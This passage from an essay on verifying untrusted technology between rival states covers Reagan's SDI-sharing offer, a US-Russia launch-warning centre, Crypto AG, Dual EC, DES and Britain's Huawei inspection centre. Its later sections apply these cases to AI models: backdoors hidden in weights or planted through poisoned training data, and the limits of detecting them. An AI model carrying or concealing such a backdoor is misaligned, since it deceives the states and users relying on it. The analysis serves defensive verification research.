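Reagan also gave up almost nothing by making the promise. His officials hoped to show by the early 1990s that a defence was feasible, and under the Reykjavik drafts nobody could deploy one before the end of 1996, almost eight years after he had to leave office. A successor would have had to persuade Congress and the armed forces to hand over the system. If the research failed, there would be nothing to hand over, and Reagan said in the final session that SDI might prove too expensive to build, according to the National Security Archive's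 second *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986). The word "benefits" was also open to interpretation, since Poindexter's options ranged from research results to the technology of the defence system itself. An insincere president could have made the same offer, so it gave Gorbachev little reason to raise his estimate of q.

Keeping the promise would have weakened America's own missile defence, though, because a state that receives such a system can study it for weaknesses. Reagan wanted the missiles gone, so this would not have troubled him, but it would have troubled any successor who still expected to need protection from Soviet missiles.

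Some evidence suggests that the offer did serve as an excuse, whatever Reagan intended. In early 1987 Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, was arguing against trading any part of SDI for missile cuts. According to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*, he reminded his colleagues that they had offered the Soviets ten years without deployment, "plus sharing, and were scorned". Officials had also seen that a related concession gave up little. In July 1986 Reagan had offered to hold off deployment for several years. In *Electronic Message From Peter Rodman of the National Security Council Staff*, Rodman suggested reassuring conservatives that this period matched "the schedule we expect to be on anyway".

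### What would have made it credible

Washington could have started by selling the Soviet Union some of the civilian equipment it was refusing to sell, as Gorbachev had more or less suggested. A milk factory would have been little evidence that the Americans would share missile interceptors, so they would have had to work up to things they minded giving away, such as drilling technology and then perhaps some tracking equipment. The open laboratories and observed tests, the most substantial part of Reagan's offer, would also have meant giving up secrets. But a Soviet general who watched a successful test would have learned that the American shield worked, and the Soviet Union would still not have had one.

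It would have helped more if the United States had handed over results and components as it developed them, and the Soviet Union had cut its missiles only as each delivery arrived. If Washington had then broken its promise, Moscow would have lost one stage of missiles instead of its whole arsenal. Baker hinted at such a sequence in his question. Early delivery would also have brought back the usual Trojan-horse risk, since Soviet engineers would have had to search American computers and software for hidden functions before trusting the country's defence to them.

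A binding treaty could have fixed the stages in writing. According to the National Security Archive, Jack Matlock, then Reagan's adviser on Soviet affairs, thinks Gorbachev made a "strategic error" at Geneva by not pressing for a written commitment. The criticism is fair, because Gorbachev would have risked little by asking, and the request would have forced the Reagan administration to decide what it was prepared to share. By Reykjavik, Reagan was offering a treaty unprompted, but neither text the Americans proposed on the last day included anything about sharing. Both provided only that each side could deploy defences after ten years. Even a treaty with a delivery schedule would have protected the Soviet Union only as far as its exit clause allowed. The 1972 missile defence treaty allowed either party to leave on six months' notice, and the United States left it in 2002.

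The United States never had to keep Reagan's promise to share a missile shield, because it did not build one. In 1993 the Clinton administration closed the programme in favour of more modest defences.

### Sharing the warnings and keeping the system

In Moscow on 4 June 2000, Presidents Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to a much smaller arrangement. Each country would keep its own satellites and radars for detecting missile launches and share what they detected through a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, staffed around the clock by American and Russian officers. The aim was to prevent a launch in response to a false alarm like the one in 1995, when a Norwegian research rocket put Russian forces on alert.

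Under the White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000), a report on a ballistic missile would give the time and place of launch, the general type of missile, its direction, and the expected place and time of impact. Reports on space rockets would omit the impact details. The two sides would begin with launches of their own long-range missiles and space rockets, then add shorter-range missiles, and finally some launches by other countries. They would exchange processed data without revealing which sensor it came from. This limited what a rival could learn about the quality of the satellites, though any report would show that the launch had been detected.

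The exchange largely avoided the problem with Reagan's promise because the warning systems already existed and each side would see every day whether the other was delivering. If one stopped, the other could stop too and would have lost very little. The two countries had also tried the idea at a temporary centre in Colorado Springs, where their officers sat together over the New Year of 2000 in case computer date errors set off false alarms.

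Both sides agreed to filter the data. Each would report another country's launch if the missile or rocket seemed likely to pass over or land on American or Russian territory, or if it thought the other side might misread the launch. At the signing, a reporter asked whether Washington would have to mention an Israeli launch that was not heading for Russia, and an American official said no, according to the American Presidency Project's *Press Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Early Warning System Agreement*. The weakness of the rule was that each side had to guess what might alarm the other. On that point, the official said that rockets launched near Russia's borders would generally qualify.

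The articles of the agreement contain no procedure for detecting deliberately false data. The protection came from the layout of the room, where each country would have its own display beside the other's. The American Presidency Project's transcript shows that the negotiators had not planned a merged picture. If one screen showed a launch and the other did not, the officers could ask each other about it face to face and call their own headquarters. An invented or concealed launch would show up as a mismatch, provided that the recipient's own sensors covered the area. Where they did not, the recipient most needed the other side's data but had nothing to check it against.

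The reassurance such a centre can offer is also limited, because a country that had really launched an attack would tell its victim that nothing was wrong. A rival's reassuring message should count for little against a clear warning from one's own radars. It is more useful when the warning is doubtful and an officer can point to a particular research rocket on a particular path. Neither country had to give up its own warning system or act on the other's data, so both risked little by taking part, and a modest benefit was enough to justify it.

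The centre never opened. According to Nextgov's *U.S., Russia launch joint missile-warning center* (2000), the plan was to convert an old schoolhouse for $7 million by June 2001, and officials at the signing expected to start exchanging data that autumn. The agreement shows where the project could have stalled, but not what stopped it. The two governments still had to settle taxes, customs duties and liability for damage, and they could do design work but not start building until they agreed on liability. Funding was also uncertain, because the American Presidency Project's *Russia-United States Joint Statement on Funding Procedures* (2000) made each side's contribution depend on available funds. The same statement made any transfer of equipment subject to both countries' export laws, so equipping the centre required the kind of permission that Gorbachev had said Washington would never give.

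## Rigged and suspected ciphers: Crypto AG, Dual EC and DES

Pakistan never accepted an American lock and Moscow never received a missile shield, so nobody could check whether the suspicions about either technology were right. Ciphers are better evidence because many states bought or adopted them, and leaked documents and later research have settled much of what those states could only guess. A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A rigged cipher still scrambles messages and keeps out most eavesdroppers, so its owner notices nothing wrong.

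### The Swiss company and its owners

For much of the Cold War, the leading supplier of cipher machines to governments was Crypto AG, a firm in Zug, Switzerland. Its founder, the Swedish engineer Boris Hagelin, had grown rich during the Second World War, when the US Army had 140,000 of his field machines built. American codebreakers could read the messages of most countries that used his early models, but they worried that his next ones would be too secure to break. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, by two technical advisers to the journalists who exposed the company, describes how the Americans responded.

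In the 1950s Hagelin informally agreed to keep his best machines from certain countries. He didn't always comply, and in 1957, with unsold stock piling up, he secretly sold 347 of them to countries the Americans had ruled out. In 1960 the CIA put the agreement in writing and paid him $600,000 for lost sales and $75,000 a year as a consultant.

In 1965 the Americans, who had been withholding good machines, began supplying rigged ones. One of Hagelin's machines could be set up so that its pattern soon repeated, which made it easy to break. Peter Jenks of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, lengthened the pattern but made it one he could predict. Crypto AG advertised the new version as more secure, and customers ordered it in large numbers. The NSA then designed the logic of the firm's first electronic machine.

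French and German intelligence offered to buy the company in 1967. After two years of hesitation, the Americans joined the Germans and shut out the French. On 4 June 1970 the West German intelligence service, the BND, bought Crypto AG for 25 million Swiss francs, about $7 million. Eight days later it transferred half the shares to the CIA. A Liechtenstein law firm hid the owners' names, and the electronics company Siemens agreed to pose as the owner if anyone asked.

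The NSA and its German counterpart weakened the machines' encryption so that an agency that knew the weakness and had enough computing power could break it. The machines did not usually transmit the key or contain a secret switch. The Americans also agreed to rewrite the instruction manuals, so that customers would have different ideas of how to use a machine securely.

More than 120 countries bought from Crypto AG, according to Greg Miller of the Washington Post, who obtained the CIA's internal history of the operation and is interviewed in NPR's *Uncovering The CIA's Audacious Operation That Gave Them Access To State Secrets*. Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, of the University of Warwick, put the number at over sixty. They may be counting only the countries named as targets in the leaked documents, since the Crypto Museum's list of those has 62. Several of these countries were American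 allies. The owners had agreed that NATO members should get secure machines, but the NSA kept removing countries from the secure list, including Italy, Spain and Belgium.

In 1988 alone, the Americans decrypted 19,000 Iranian messages, 80 to 90% of Iran's traffic. During the Camp David talks between Egypt and Israel, President Carter's team knew what the Egyptian delegation was telling Cairo. The National Security Archive's *Operation Condor Countries Used Crypto AG Devices Without Realizing the CIA Owned* (2020) describes how the South American dictatorships that hunted down dissidents together also used the machines. Although the Americans followed Iran's deliberations throughout the hostage crisis that began in 1979, they could not free the hostages before Carter left office.

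### Who suspected, and whom it helped

The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines. Miller says Moscow would not trust its secrets to a Western company and could build its own equipment. That ability probably mattered as much as the distrust. Like Pakistan with its locks, Moscow had little to gain from a foreign product, so even a slight suspicion justified refusing it.

Iran had suspicions too, but it kept buying. Its officials questioned Hans Bühler, Crypto AG's best salesman, after the 1986 bombing of a Berlin discotheque. In March 1992 they arrested him and held him for nine months. Miller says the interrogators asked what was wrong with the machines. The Crypto Museum says the Iranians never raised the matter, and that the CIA thought they wanted Bühler as a bargaining chip for an Iranian under arrest in Switzerland. Miller may be describing the questions in the cell, and the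 Crypto Museum the formal accusations. Bühler could not have told the Iranians anything, because the company had never told him who owned it.

Iraq protected itself better. By the late 1980s Saddam Hussein was insisting on Iraqi-made cipher equipment, and Crypto AG lost most of its market there.

Suspicion could also push customers toward the rigged product. Gretag, a Swiss competitor, made machines whose messages the NSA could not read, so Western intelligence spread rumours that the machines were insecure. After the Soviet Union collapsed, its former allies no longer wanted Soviet cipher machines, and Crypto AG, based in Zug, saw these states as a new market. They had good reason to distrust Moscow, but that was not evidence of whether Crypto AG was trustworthy.

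Inspection was little more effective, even in Switzerland, where Crypto AG built the machines. *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the parliamentary delegation that oversees the Swiss intelligence services (GPDel), describes two investigations. In 1977 the firm's former head of research told the Swiss federal police that German and American intelligence owned the firm and that it built weaknesses into machines for export. The army's signals office wanted to examine a suspect machine from abroad but did not get one until 1982. A year later it reported that it could neither prove nor rule out tampering, though the circuits did not match the user manual. After Bühler came home and went to the press, the police questioned him and 20 other people connected with the company. Only two could say anything about rigged machines, and in 1995 the police closed the case without discovering who owned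 the firm.

Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had already learned about the owners and the weak machines in the autumn of 1993, but it told the police that it had no sign that foreign intelligence was behind the company. It wanted to read the weak machines' traffic itself, and later did so with American consent.

The Crypto AG machines that Switzerland used were secure. GPDel attributes this partly to Swiss experts, who could test the machines and influence their design, and concludes that a government needs its own cryptographers and domestic suppliers. The advice about cryptographers is more convincing than the advice about suppliers, because Crypto AG was a domestic supplier and GPDel found that another Swiss firm had sold insecure machines to the federal administration, including the intelligence services. GPDel adds that the supplier should be demonstrably Swiss-owned, but neither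 the police nor Crypto AG's customers could establish whether Crypto AG was.

The Germans sold their share to the CIA in 1994 because the Bühler affair had made them nervous. The CIA kept the business going until 2018. The German broadcaster ZDF, the Washington Post and Swiss television exposed the operation on 11 February 2020, using the CIA's own history and German papers. GPDel, which obtained the CIA history from the Swiss intelligence service, has no doubt that it is genuine.

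The states that the CIA had spied on said very little. Swissinfo explains that any government that commented would have been admitting its own negligence. The case weakens the hope that fear of discovery will keep suppliers honest, since this supplier gathered intelligence for half a century and faced hardly any official protest.

By the late 1980s the NSA was finding it harder to design weaknesses that would survive academic scrutiny, because university researchers had begun to publish on cryptography. They could examine any cipher whose design was public, though this did not necessarily rule out a hidden function.

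### Dual EC: a backdoor in plain sight

Computers need random numbers to make secret keys. They usually get these numbers from a generator, a program that turns a short secret number into a long stream of numbers that look random. Anyone who can predict the stream can work out the keys. In June 2006 the American agency NIST published a standard with four such generators, including one from the NSA called Dual EC, whose full design was public.

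Dual EC uses an elliptic curve, which for this purpose is a large set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. Adding together s copies of a point Q gives the point sQ. This is quick to compute even when s is enormous, but nobody knows a practical way to find s from Q and sQ.

The standard fixes two points, P and Q. The generator keeps a secret number s, and in each round it does two things:

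1. It computes sQ and outputs the point's x-coordinate, leaving off the first 16 bits.
2. It computes sP, and the x-coordinate of that point becomes the new s.

Now suppose that someone knows a number e such that P = eQ. That person sees one output and tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits. One of them gives the point sQ (or its mirror image, which works just as well). Multiplying by e gives

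e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP

and the x-coordinate of sP is the generator's next secret number. From there it is easy to calculate everything the generator will produce. The next output shows which of the 65,536 guesses was right.

A suitable e exists for any P and Q on the curve, so its existence doesn't show that anyone rigged the points. The danger is that somebody may know it. A designer can choose e first and use it to calculate one point from the other in a fraction of a second. The two points look exactly like honestly chosen ones, and anyone else who wants to find e has to solve the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, whose difficulty makes elliptic-curve cryptography secure.

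Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two cryptographers at Microsoft, gave the warning at a conference in August 2007, showing how the trick would work without accusing anyone of using it. The standard let users generate their own points, but products that needed government certification had to use the published ones. On 5 September 2013, the New York Times, the Guardian and ProPublica reported on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The Times wrote that internal NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. NIST advised against using Dual EC within days, dropped it from a draft of the revised standard in April 2014 and published the final version without it in June 2015, almost eight years after the warning.

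The acceptance condition would have ruled out Dual EC from the start. The same standard offered three other generators, all much faster, so B was zero or less and any suspicion was reason to refuse. Some companies used Dual EC anyway. The security firm RSA made it the default in one of its products, and Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that included making it the default. RSA denied knowingly weakening its product.

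A backdoor of this kind should be useful only to whoever holds e, but that protection can fail. Juniper, an American maker of network equipment, used Dual EC in its firewalls with a Q of its own. In 2012 intruders got into its code and replaced that Q with another, presumably one whose secret number they knew. Juniper did not announce that it had found unauthorized code until December 2015.

Publication still helped. Shumow and Ferguson, two outsiders, found the possible backdoor in 14 months using only the published description, whereas the Swiss signals office had a physical machine and could not decide whether it was rigged. But the description could not reveal whether the NSA knew e.

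### DES: suspecting the wrong part

In the 1970s American cryptographers accused the NSA of rigging another published cipher, and they were half right. IBM had submitted a design for what became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the American government adopted for unclassified data in 1977, after the NSA had reviewed it. The published cipher had different substitution tables from IBM's design and a key of only 56 bits, compared with 128 in an earlier IBM cipher. The tables, which replace each group of six bits with four others, do more than any other part of the cipher to confuse an attacker. Neither IBM nor the NSA would explain how they had chosen the numbers in the tables, and critics suspected a hidden shortcut for breaking the cipher.

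In 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published an attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets the cipher to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then studies how the encrypted messages differ, which gradually reveals the key. The attack quickly broke several other ciphers. DES resisted it very well, since breaking it took about 140 trillion chosen messages, and Biham and Shamir found that DES would have been far weaker with random tables. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, who had worked on the cipher at IBM, explained that the team knew about the attack by 1974 and designed the tables to resist it. They kept this secret after discussions with the NSA, because explaining the tables would have revealed an attack that worked against many other ciphers.

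Accounts differ on who strengthened the tables. According to a declassified internal NSA history, the agency worked with IBM to strengthen them, but some of IBM's designers have insisted that they did the work themselves. In either case, the tables protected DES users, even though they had looked like the most suspicious part of the cipher.

The key length was the real weakness. According to the same NSA history, the agency wanted a key of 48 bits, IBM wanted 64, and they settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the work of trying every key, so the drop from 64 to 56 reduced that work by a factor of 256. In 1977 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford estimated that a $20 million machine could find a key in about a day. Few organizations other than large intelligence agencies would have paid for one. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built such a machine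 for less than $250,000 and found a key in 56 hours.

Unlike the weaknesses in Crypto AG's machines, the length of the DES key was visible to anyone. Banks that thought it too short could run the cipher three times with different keys, and many did, without the NSA's permission or help. Users have no comparable remedy for a weakness that only the supplier knows about.

### Constants anyone can check, and open contests

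Designers who want to avoid the suspicion that surrounded the DES tables now often take their constants from a source they could not have tampered with. SHA-256, a widely used function for fingerprinting files, takes 64 of its constants from the cube roots of the first 64 prime numbers. The NSA designed SHA-256, but anybody can recalculate these constants, which helped cryptographers to accept it. The same approach would have removed the doubt about Dual EC, because nobody could have chosen e first if NIST had generated Q by putting a public phrase through a fixed scrambling procedure.

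A designer can still exploit this method by choosing the recipe for the constants. Cube roots, square roots, sines and the digits of pi all seem innocent, and each can be processed in several reasonable ways. A designer who knows a secret weakness that affects one curve in a million can keep trying recipes until one produces a weak curve. Daniel Bernstein, Tanja Lange and colleagues showed this in 2014 by using plausible recipes to produce curves with the string "BADA55" in their constants. It is safer for a group of rivals to agree on the recipe before anyone calculates the result.

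To replace DES, NIST held an open contest. It asked for designs in 1997, accepted 15 from teams in several countries and published them all. The competing teams had good reason to attack each other's entries, and they did so at public conferences. NIST cut the field to five in 1999. In 2000 it chose Rijndael, designed by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). The AES substitution table comes from a short formula that the designers explained. The shortest AES key has 128 bits, and the 1998 machine would need about 60 billion billion years, on average, to find one.

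In 2003 the NSA approved AES for protecting American secrets. This was better evidence that the cipher was secure than any assurance, because a flaw that a rival could discover would now hurt the United States too. The same approval would have been weaker evidence for Dual EC, because a supplier can safely use a backdoored system if it alone holds the secret number.

NIST, which had chosen AES through a contest, published Dual EC five years later without one. When the NSA offered two new ciphers, Simon and Speck, to the International Organization for Standardization, experts from Germany, Japan and Israel were among those who objected, partly because of Dual EC. The organization dropped both ciphers in 2018. Nobody had published a practical break of either one at full strength, but the experts were choosing ciphers for their own countries and had alternatives.

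### What carries over to AI training

Using constants with a visible origin would only partly work for AI. A cipher designer can take constants from cube roots because many other numbers would do equally well, but no simple formula could produce an AI model's weights, which have to come from training. The developer can still use random numbers with a visible origin to set the starting weights and the order of the training data, and can publish the code and data. A recipient could then, in principle, repeat the training and compare the results.

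In practice, this would cost about as much as the original training. The results may also differ slightly, because chips working in parallel can add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. A cheaper method is for the supplier to save the weights at regular intervals and let the recipient repeat a random selection of the stages between saves. If the supplier tampered with one of 1,000 stages, a recipient that repeats 50 has a 5% chance of catching it. To reach the 48% detection rate required in the earlier worked example, it would have to repeat 480, or nearly half the training. If the supplier had to tamper with ten stages to make the backdoor last, repeating about 65 would be enough.

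But even a perfect repetition of the training shows only that the weights came from the published data. If the supplier had planted corrupted examples in that data, the recipient would reproduce the backdoor. The recipient would have to check the data separately, and the data for a large model runs to trillions of words.

Open contests would also work well for methods of testing models or of checking how much computing power a data centre has used. Such a method can be short enough for outsiders to study line by line, and rival states could each submit one and try to break the other's. A supplier that hardened a method against an attack it refused to disclose would still face IBM's problem with DES, because the unexplained changes would look like sabotage.

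A contest would reveal much less about a finished model. Cryptographers agree on what breaking a cipher means, and they attacked the AES candidates for years while the designs stayed almost unchanged. Developers replace their models every few months and have no comparable definition of a backdoor-free model. For some kinds of model, a mathematical proof shows, under standard assumptions, that no practical test can find a backdoor. A recipient that distrusts every existing copy of AES can write its own from the published description and check the output against published examples. To do the same with a model, it would have to train one itself.

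## Britain's inspection centre for Huawei equipment

A cryptographer can read the full description of AES in an afternoon, but the software in a telephone network is far too long for that, and its manufacturer normally keeps it secret. Britain dealt with the secrecy by getting the Chinese company Huawei, whose equipment had spread through British networks since the mid-2000s, to let British inspectors read its source code. The inspectors had been working for almost ten years when the government decided to remove Huawei from 5G, the newest generation of mobile networks.

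### Who ran the centre

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei's British subsidiary owned it, and Huawei paid for it and employed its staff, who numbered 38 at the end of 2018. But all of them needed the security clearance that Britain requires of its own intelligence officers, and GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, took the lead in choosing the centre's senior managers. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018*, three recruits who had started work under escort failed the vetting in 2017 and had to leave.

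Huawei paid the centre's inspectors and so could put pressure on them, which is why Britain added an oversight board in 2014. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that defends British networks, chaired the board. A Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from Huawei, the government, the centre itself and the operators BT and Vodafone. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ made the decision if members disagreed. Each year the accountants Ernst & Young checked whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with the centre's budget, staff or findings, and they reported no major concerns.

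The board wrote a yearly report for the prime minister's National Security Adviser. It covered whether the centre was independent and competent, and how far Britain could control the risks of using Huawei. The adviser used it to reassure ministers and Parliament, or to warn them. The board also published its reports, so operators without a seat on the board could learn what was wrong with their equipment.

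Huawei also took a risk by agreeing to the inspections, because the inspectors were finding weaknesses in products it sold around the world and reported to an agency that also spies on foreign networks. From 2012, they sent each finding to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time, unless the flaw was of national significance. In that case, Huawei might have to wait for the full details while Britain protected itself. This exception applied in 2019, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020*.

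For the first six years, Huawei's headquarters sent the inspectors in Banbury only the code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised the rest in December 2016, and the board thought that the company had supplied full code since 2017.

### What the inspectors found

In 2017 the board concluded that the centre had met its obligation to provide assurance about the risks. In 2018 it offered "only limited assurance", because the inspectors could not show that the code they read was the code running in British networks, and because Huawei was not properly controlling software it had taken from other companies. Many products depended on an old operating system whose maker would end regular support in 2020, though Huawei expected the products to last beyond that.

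The findings in the HCSEC Oversight Board's next report, *Annual Report 2019*, were worse. The inspectors had completed 39 product evaluations in 2018, up from 27 the year before, and had reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to the operators. Some were elementary, such as default passwords and flaws that let an outsider crash the equipment. One version of the software for a 4G base station, which connects phones to the network by radio, contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions, along with 304 partial copies. Fixing a flaw in OpenSSL would have meant finding and correcting every affected copy.

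A later version of the software had only six complete copies of OpenSSL, which was an improvement. It still appeared to contain ten publicly known flaws from OpenSSL, some dating back to 2006.

The inspectors also counted how often the base station's code called unsafe functions. A typical unsafe function copies data without checking that the destination has room for it, and an attacker can use this to overwrite neighbouring memory and sometimes take control of the machine. On a circuit board that handled traffic from untrusted sources, the inspectors found more than 600 direct calls to unsafe memory-copying functions and more than 5,000 to safe ones, so about 11% were unsafe. Of the calls to functions that copy text, 22% were unsafe.

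In several places a programmer had redefined a safe function so that it called an unsafe one. Anyone searching the source code for unsafe functions would have seen only the safe name. A saboteur might do this, but so might a hurried programmer trying to get past the company's checks, since Huawei's own rules required safe coding. The board suggested the second explanation, saying that some developers might be "actively working to hide bad coding practice".

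The NCSC did not believe that the defects came from Chinese state interference. The type of defect supports that judgement. There were hundreds of ordinary mistakes that any competent attacker, including China's enemies, could exploit. A state that wanted private access would have preferred something like Dual EC, which only the holder of a secret number could exploit. But Chinese intelligence could have benefited from the mistakes without planting them, if it could read the code and find them first. A deliberate flaw would also have been very hard to recognize among several hundred accidental ones.

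The judgement covered only the defects that the inspectors had found. Huawei (2019) announced that the report "confirms that so-called 'backdoors' in Huawei technology do not exist", but the board had made no such statement.

Huawei accepted the criticism of its engineering and promised to spend $2 billion over five years on changing how it wrote software. The HCSEC Oversight Board called this a proposed budget for unspecified activities. Huawei fixed particular faults when the inspectors pressed it. By the start of 2021 only a quarter of the circuit boards with the old operating system still needed attention, according to the board's *Annual Report 2021*, and Huawei had dealt with every vulnerability reported to it in 2020. But the inspectors saw no overall improvement in the quality of new code that year.

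### Matching the code to the equipment

A program called a compiler translates source code into a binary, the machine instructions that the equipment runs. The inspectors read the source code, but British networks ran binaries that Huawei had compiled in China. A dishonest supplier could have shown the inspectors clean source code and shipped a binary compiled from different code.

The usual remedy is a reproducible build, a way of compiling software so that anyone who starts with the same source code, tools and settings gets exactly the same binary. The recipient compiles its own copy and compares it with the one the supplier delivered. If even one bit differs, the two copies were not built from the same source code, tools and settings.

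Much ordinary software fails this test for harmless reasons. A compiler may write the date into the binary, or process files in whatever order the disk lists them. The British therefore set Huawei a slightly easier test, binary equivalence, which allowed differences that the inspectors could explain.

The centre first tried to match Huawei's source code to its binaries in 2011 and failed because it did not have all the code. When the full code arrived, the inspectors found that Huawei's process for compiling it was disorderly. The build machines still contained files from earlier jobs, some of the tools were long out of date, and some could produce different results from the same input. By mid-2018 Huawei and the inspectors had managed a repeatable build for one of four trial products, a piece of broadband equipment, but no British operator could install that build because it needed versions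 of other software that their networks did not have.

By the end of 2019 the inspectors had matched eight builds, and Huawei had promised to meet the standard for every official version of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020. The NCSC was pleased with the eight matches but doubted the progress would last, because Huawei was doing the work as a special project for Britain instead of changing how it built all its software.

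The board pointed out that even a perfect match does not show whether the code is any good. A match also does not rule out a backdoor added by the compiler. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a compiler that inserted a backdoor into the programs it translated, although their source code was clean. A recipient that used the same compiler as the supplier would reproduce the backdoor and still get a perfect match.

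### Why the check is harder for an AI model

For an AI model, training takes the place of compiling. Developers can seldom repeat it exactly, because parallel chips vary the order in which they add numbers, and rounding can make the result depend on that order. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, subtracting 10¹⁶ from 10¹⁶ and then adding 1 gives 1. Adding 1 to 10¹⁶ first and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0, because the computer rounds the sum back to 10¹⁶. Each training step starts from the result of the previous one, so small differences can grow until two runs have clearly different weights, even if nobody tampered with either.

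A developer can force the chips to keep to a fixed order, which slows them somewhat. The recipient would then need the same kind of chips, running the same software in the same arrangement, and would need to reproduce every interruption that affected the original run.

When a Huawei binary did not match, an inspector could at least trace the difference to a date stamp or a leftover file. Two mismatched sets of weights differ slightly in billions of numbers, and nobody can tell the cause by inspecting them. The recipient could ignore small differences, but a supplier might be able to hide a backdoor within whatever margin the recipient allowed.

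A recipient with an AI model's weights can more easily confirm that the model in use is the one its experts examined. It has the exact file that its computers will run, so it can check the file's digital fingerprint. Huawei's customers could not do this, because the inspectors worked from source code, which is much easier to read than the binary that the equipment ran. But reading a model's training code reveals little about how the model will behave, so governments have turned to testing finished models for hidden functions.

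### Why Britain removed Huawei anyway

On 28 January 2020, after two years of damning reports, the British government decided to let Huawei stay in the country's networks as a high-risk supplier. Ministers thus thought that bad code and distrust of Beijing justified strict limits but not removal. Operators were to keep Huawei out of the core, the central part of the network that directs traffic, and to use it for no more than 35% of the 5G equipment closer to customers. The centre in Banbury would carry on.

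Less than six months later, the government changed its mind. On 14 July Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, told Parliament that operators could not buy new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and would have to remove their existing Huawei 5G equipment by 2027. ITPro's *UK gov bans Huawei from 5G network in major U-turn* reports that he warned the decision would delay 5G by up to two years.

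The inspectors had not discovered a backdoor in the meantime. The board had no input into the change of policy, and said in its 2020 report that British networks were no more vulnerable than the year before. American law, however, had changed. In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts the sale of American technology to the companies named there. In May 2020 it extended the restrictions to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American tools.

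Because of the sanctions, Huawei began replacing American components with others that the inspectors did not know, and new hardware takes more work to examine than revised software. The sanctions probably also made it harder for Huawei to get support for the old operating system. The centre was itself on the sanctions list because it was part of Huawei's British subsidiary, and it had trouble buying testing equipment. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a separate company to get it off the list.

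In its advice to operators, the NCSC argued that the new American rules would make it harder to provide enough assurance about some Huawei products. In terms of the acceptance condition, inspectors had become less likely to catch a hidden function. Depending on Huawei had also become riskier, and the benefit of its cheap, good equipment was shrinking, because Huawei could no longer count on its own suppliers.

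This technical argument had a political cause. Washington had adopted the sanctions to weaken Huawei and had been pressing Britain for a ban throughout. The government also faced pressure at home, where 38 of its own MPs had rebelled over Huawei in March. A technical reason for changing course was convenient, and it is impossible to tell how much weight ministers would have given it without the pressure. The timetable suggests they were not worried about an imminent attack through the equipment already installed. BT and Vodafone had said they needed at least five years to remove it, and the government gave them more than seven.

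### Where removal stands

The government gave the policy legal force in 2022 with a direction to 35 network operators. BT's mobile network, EE, met the 35% limit that applied from the end of July 2023. BT then missed the deadline for removing Huawei from its core network, according to ISPreview's *BT miss deadline to remove all Huawei kit from UK core network* (2024). BT's technology chief told an interviewer that by March 2026 the company had removed Huawei from its 5G radio network and most of its 4G radio network. The work cost hundreds of millions of pounds, according to The Mainstream's *BT CTO says Ericsson and Nokia stepped up after Huawei exit* (2026).

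The deadline for removing Huawei equipment from all 5G networks is the end of 2027. Tarre (2026), in *Huawei swap-out blamed as London 5G lags UK rivals*, reports that the work has taken longer than expected and cites a connectivity specialist who blames it for London's poor 5G service. The public cannot easily check each operator's progress. In *Freedom of Information request* (2026), a reply to a request for a list of breaches, the regulator Ofcom explains that it reports on progress to the minister but holds no such list. The ministry would have it, and Ofcom warns that national security might be a reason to refuse future requests.

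Equipment still needs to be inspected even after one supplier is removed. In its latest security report, Ofcom (2026) found that more than half of the largest telecoms providers considered it uneconomic or impractical to test new equipment properly before signing a contract. Ofcom also named Salt Typhoon, a hacking group based in China, as the main threat to British networks that year. The group had got into networks in 80 countries through suppliers and ageing systems, so China could be a danger even when it was not the supplier.

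### Updates and intentions

The Banbury centre gave Britain detailed knowledge of equipment it already owned, and the NCSC credited it with making even limited assurance possible. Inspectors found flaws that Huawei had missed or ignored, so operators could protect themselves while they waited for repairs. This was useful whether or not the Chinese government intended any harm.

Each result, however, applied only to the version the inspectors had examined. The NCSC wanted every relevant product inspected at least once every two years. If a supplier issued an update every three months, an inspection every two years would cover one version in eight. Huawei's updates often changed much of the product, and in 2019 the centre had to examine five versions of the same 5G base station for four operators. An update can also make a product less secure. When Huawei repaired a set of critical flaws in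 broadband equipment that year, it added a command that switched off some of its other defences. The NCSC attributed this to a lack of security awareness. The inspectors caught it, but a hostile supplier could send a harmful update during a crisis and need it to work for only a few hours.

Neither the inspectors nor the board could find out what the Chinese government might order Huawei to do. IT World Canada noted that the board, as usual, did not address the Chinese law that requires companies to work with the country's intelligence agencies. Huawei's engineers could have written the code honestly and still have had to obey such an order later.

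The Russian antivirus company Kaspersky met the same objection with a scheme it ran itself. In September 2017 the American government told its agencies to remove Kaspersky's software, because Moscow might force the company to help it spy. Kaspersky opened a "transparency centre" in Zurich in 2018, and later others around the world. Governments and business customers could make an appointment to read the source code, look at past updates and compile the program themselves to compare it with the released version. That comparison made the scheme better in one respect than what Huawei first offered Britain. But Kaspersky set the terms, and a visiting expert could hardly learn as much as a permanent staff.

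The centres did not persuade the US government. In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned Kaspersky from selling its software in the United States, and from updating it there after 29 September. The department based its case on Russia's power over the company and the software's deep access to customers' computers, so it did not need to show that the code contained a backdoor. It concluded that no safeguard short of a ban would be enough.

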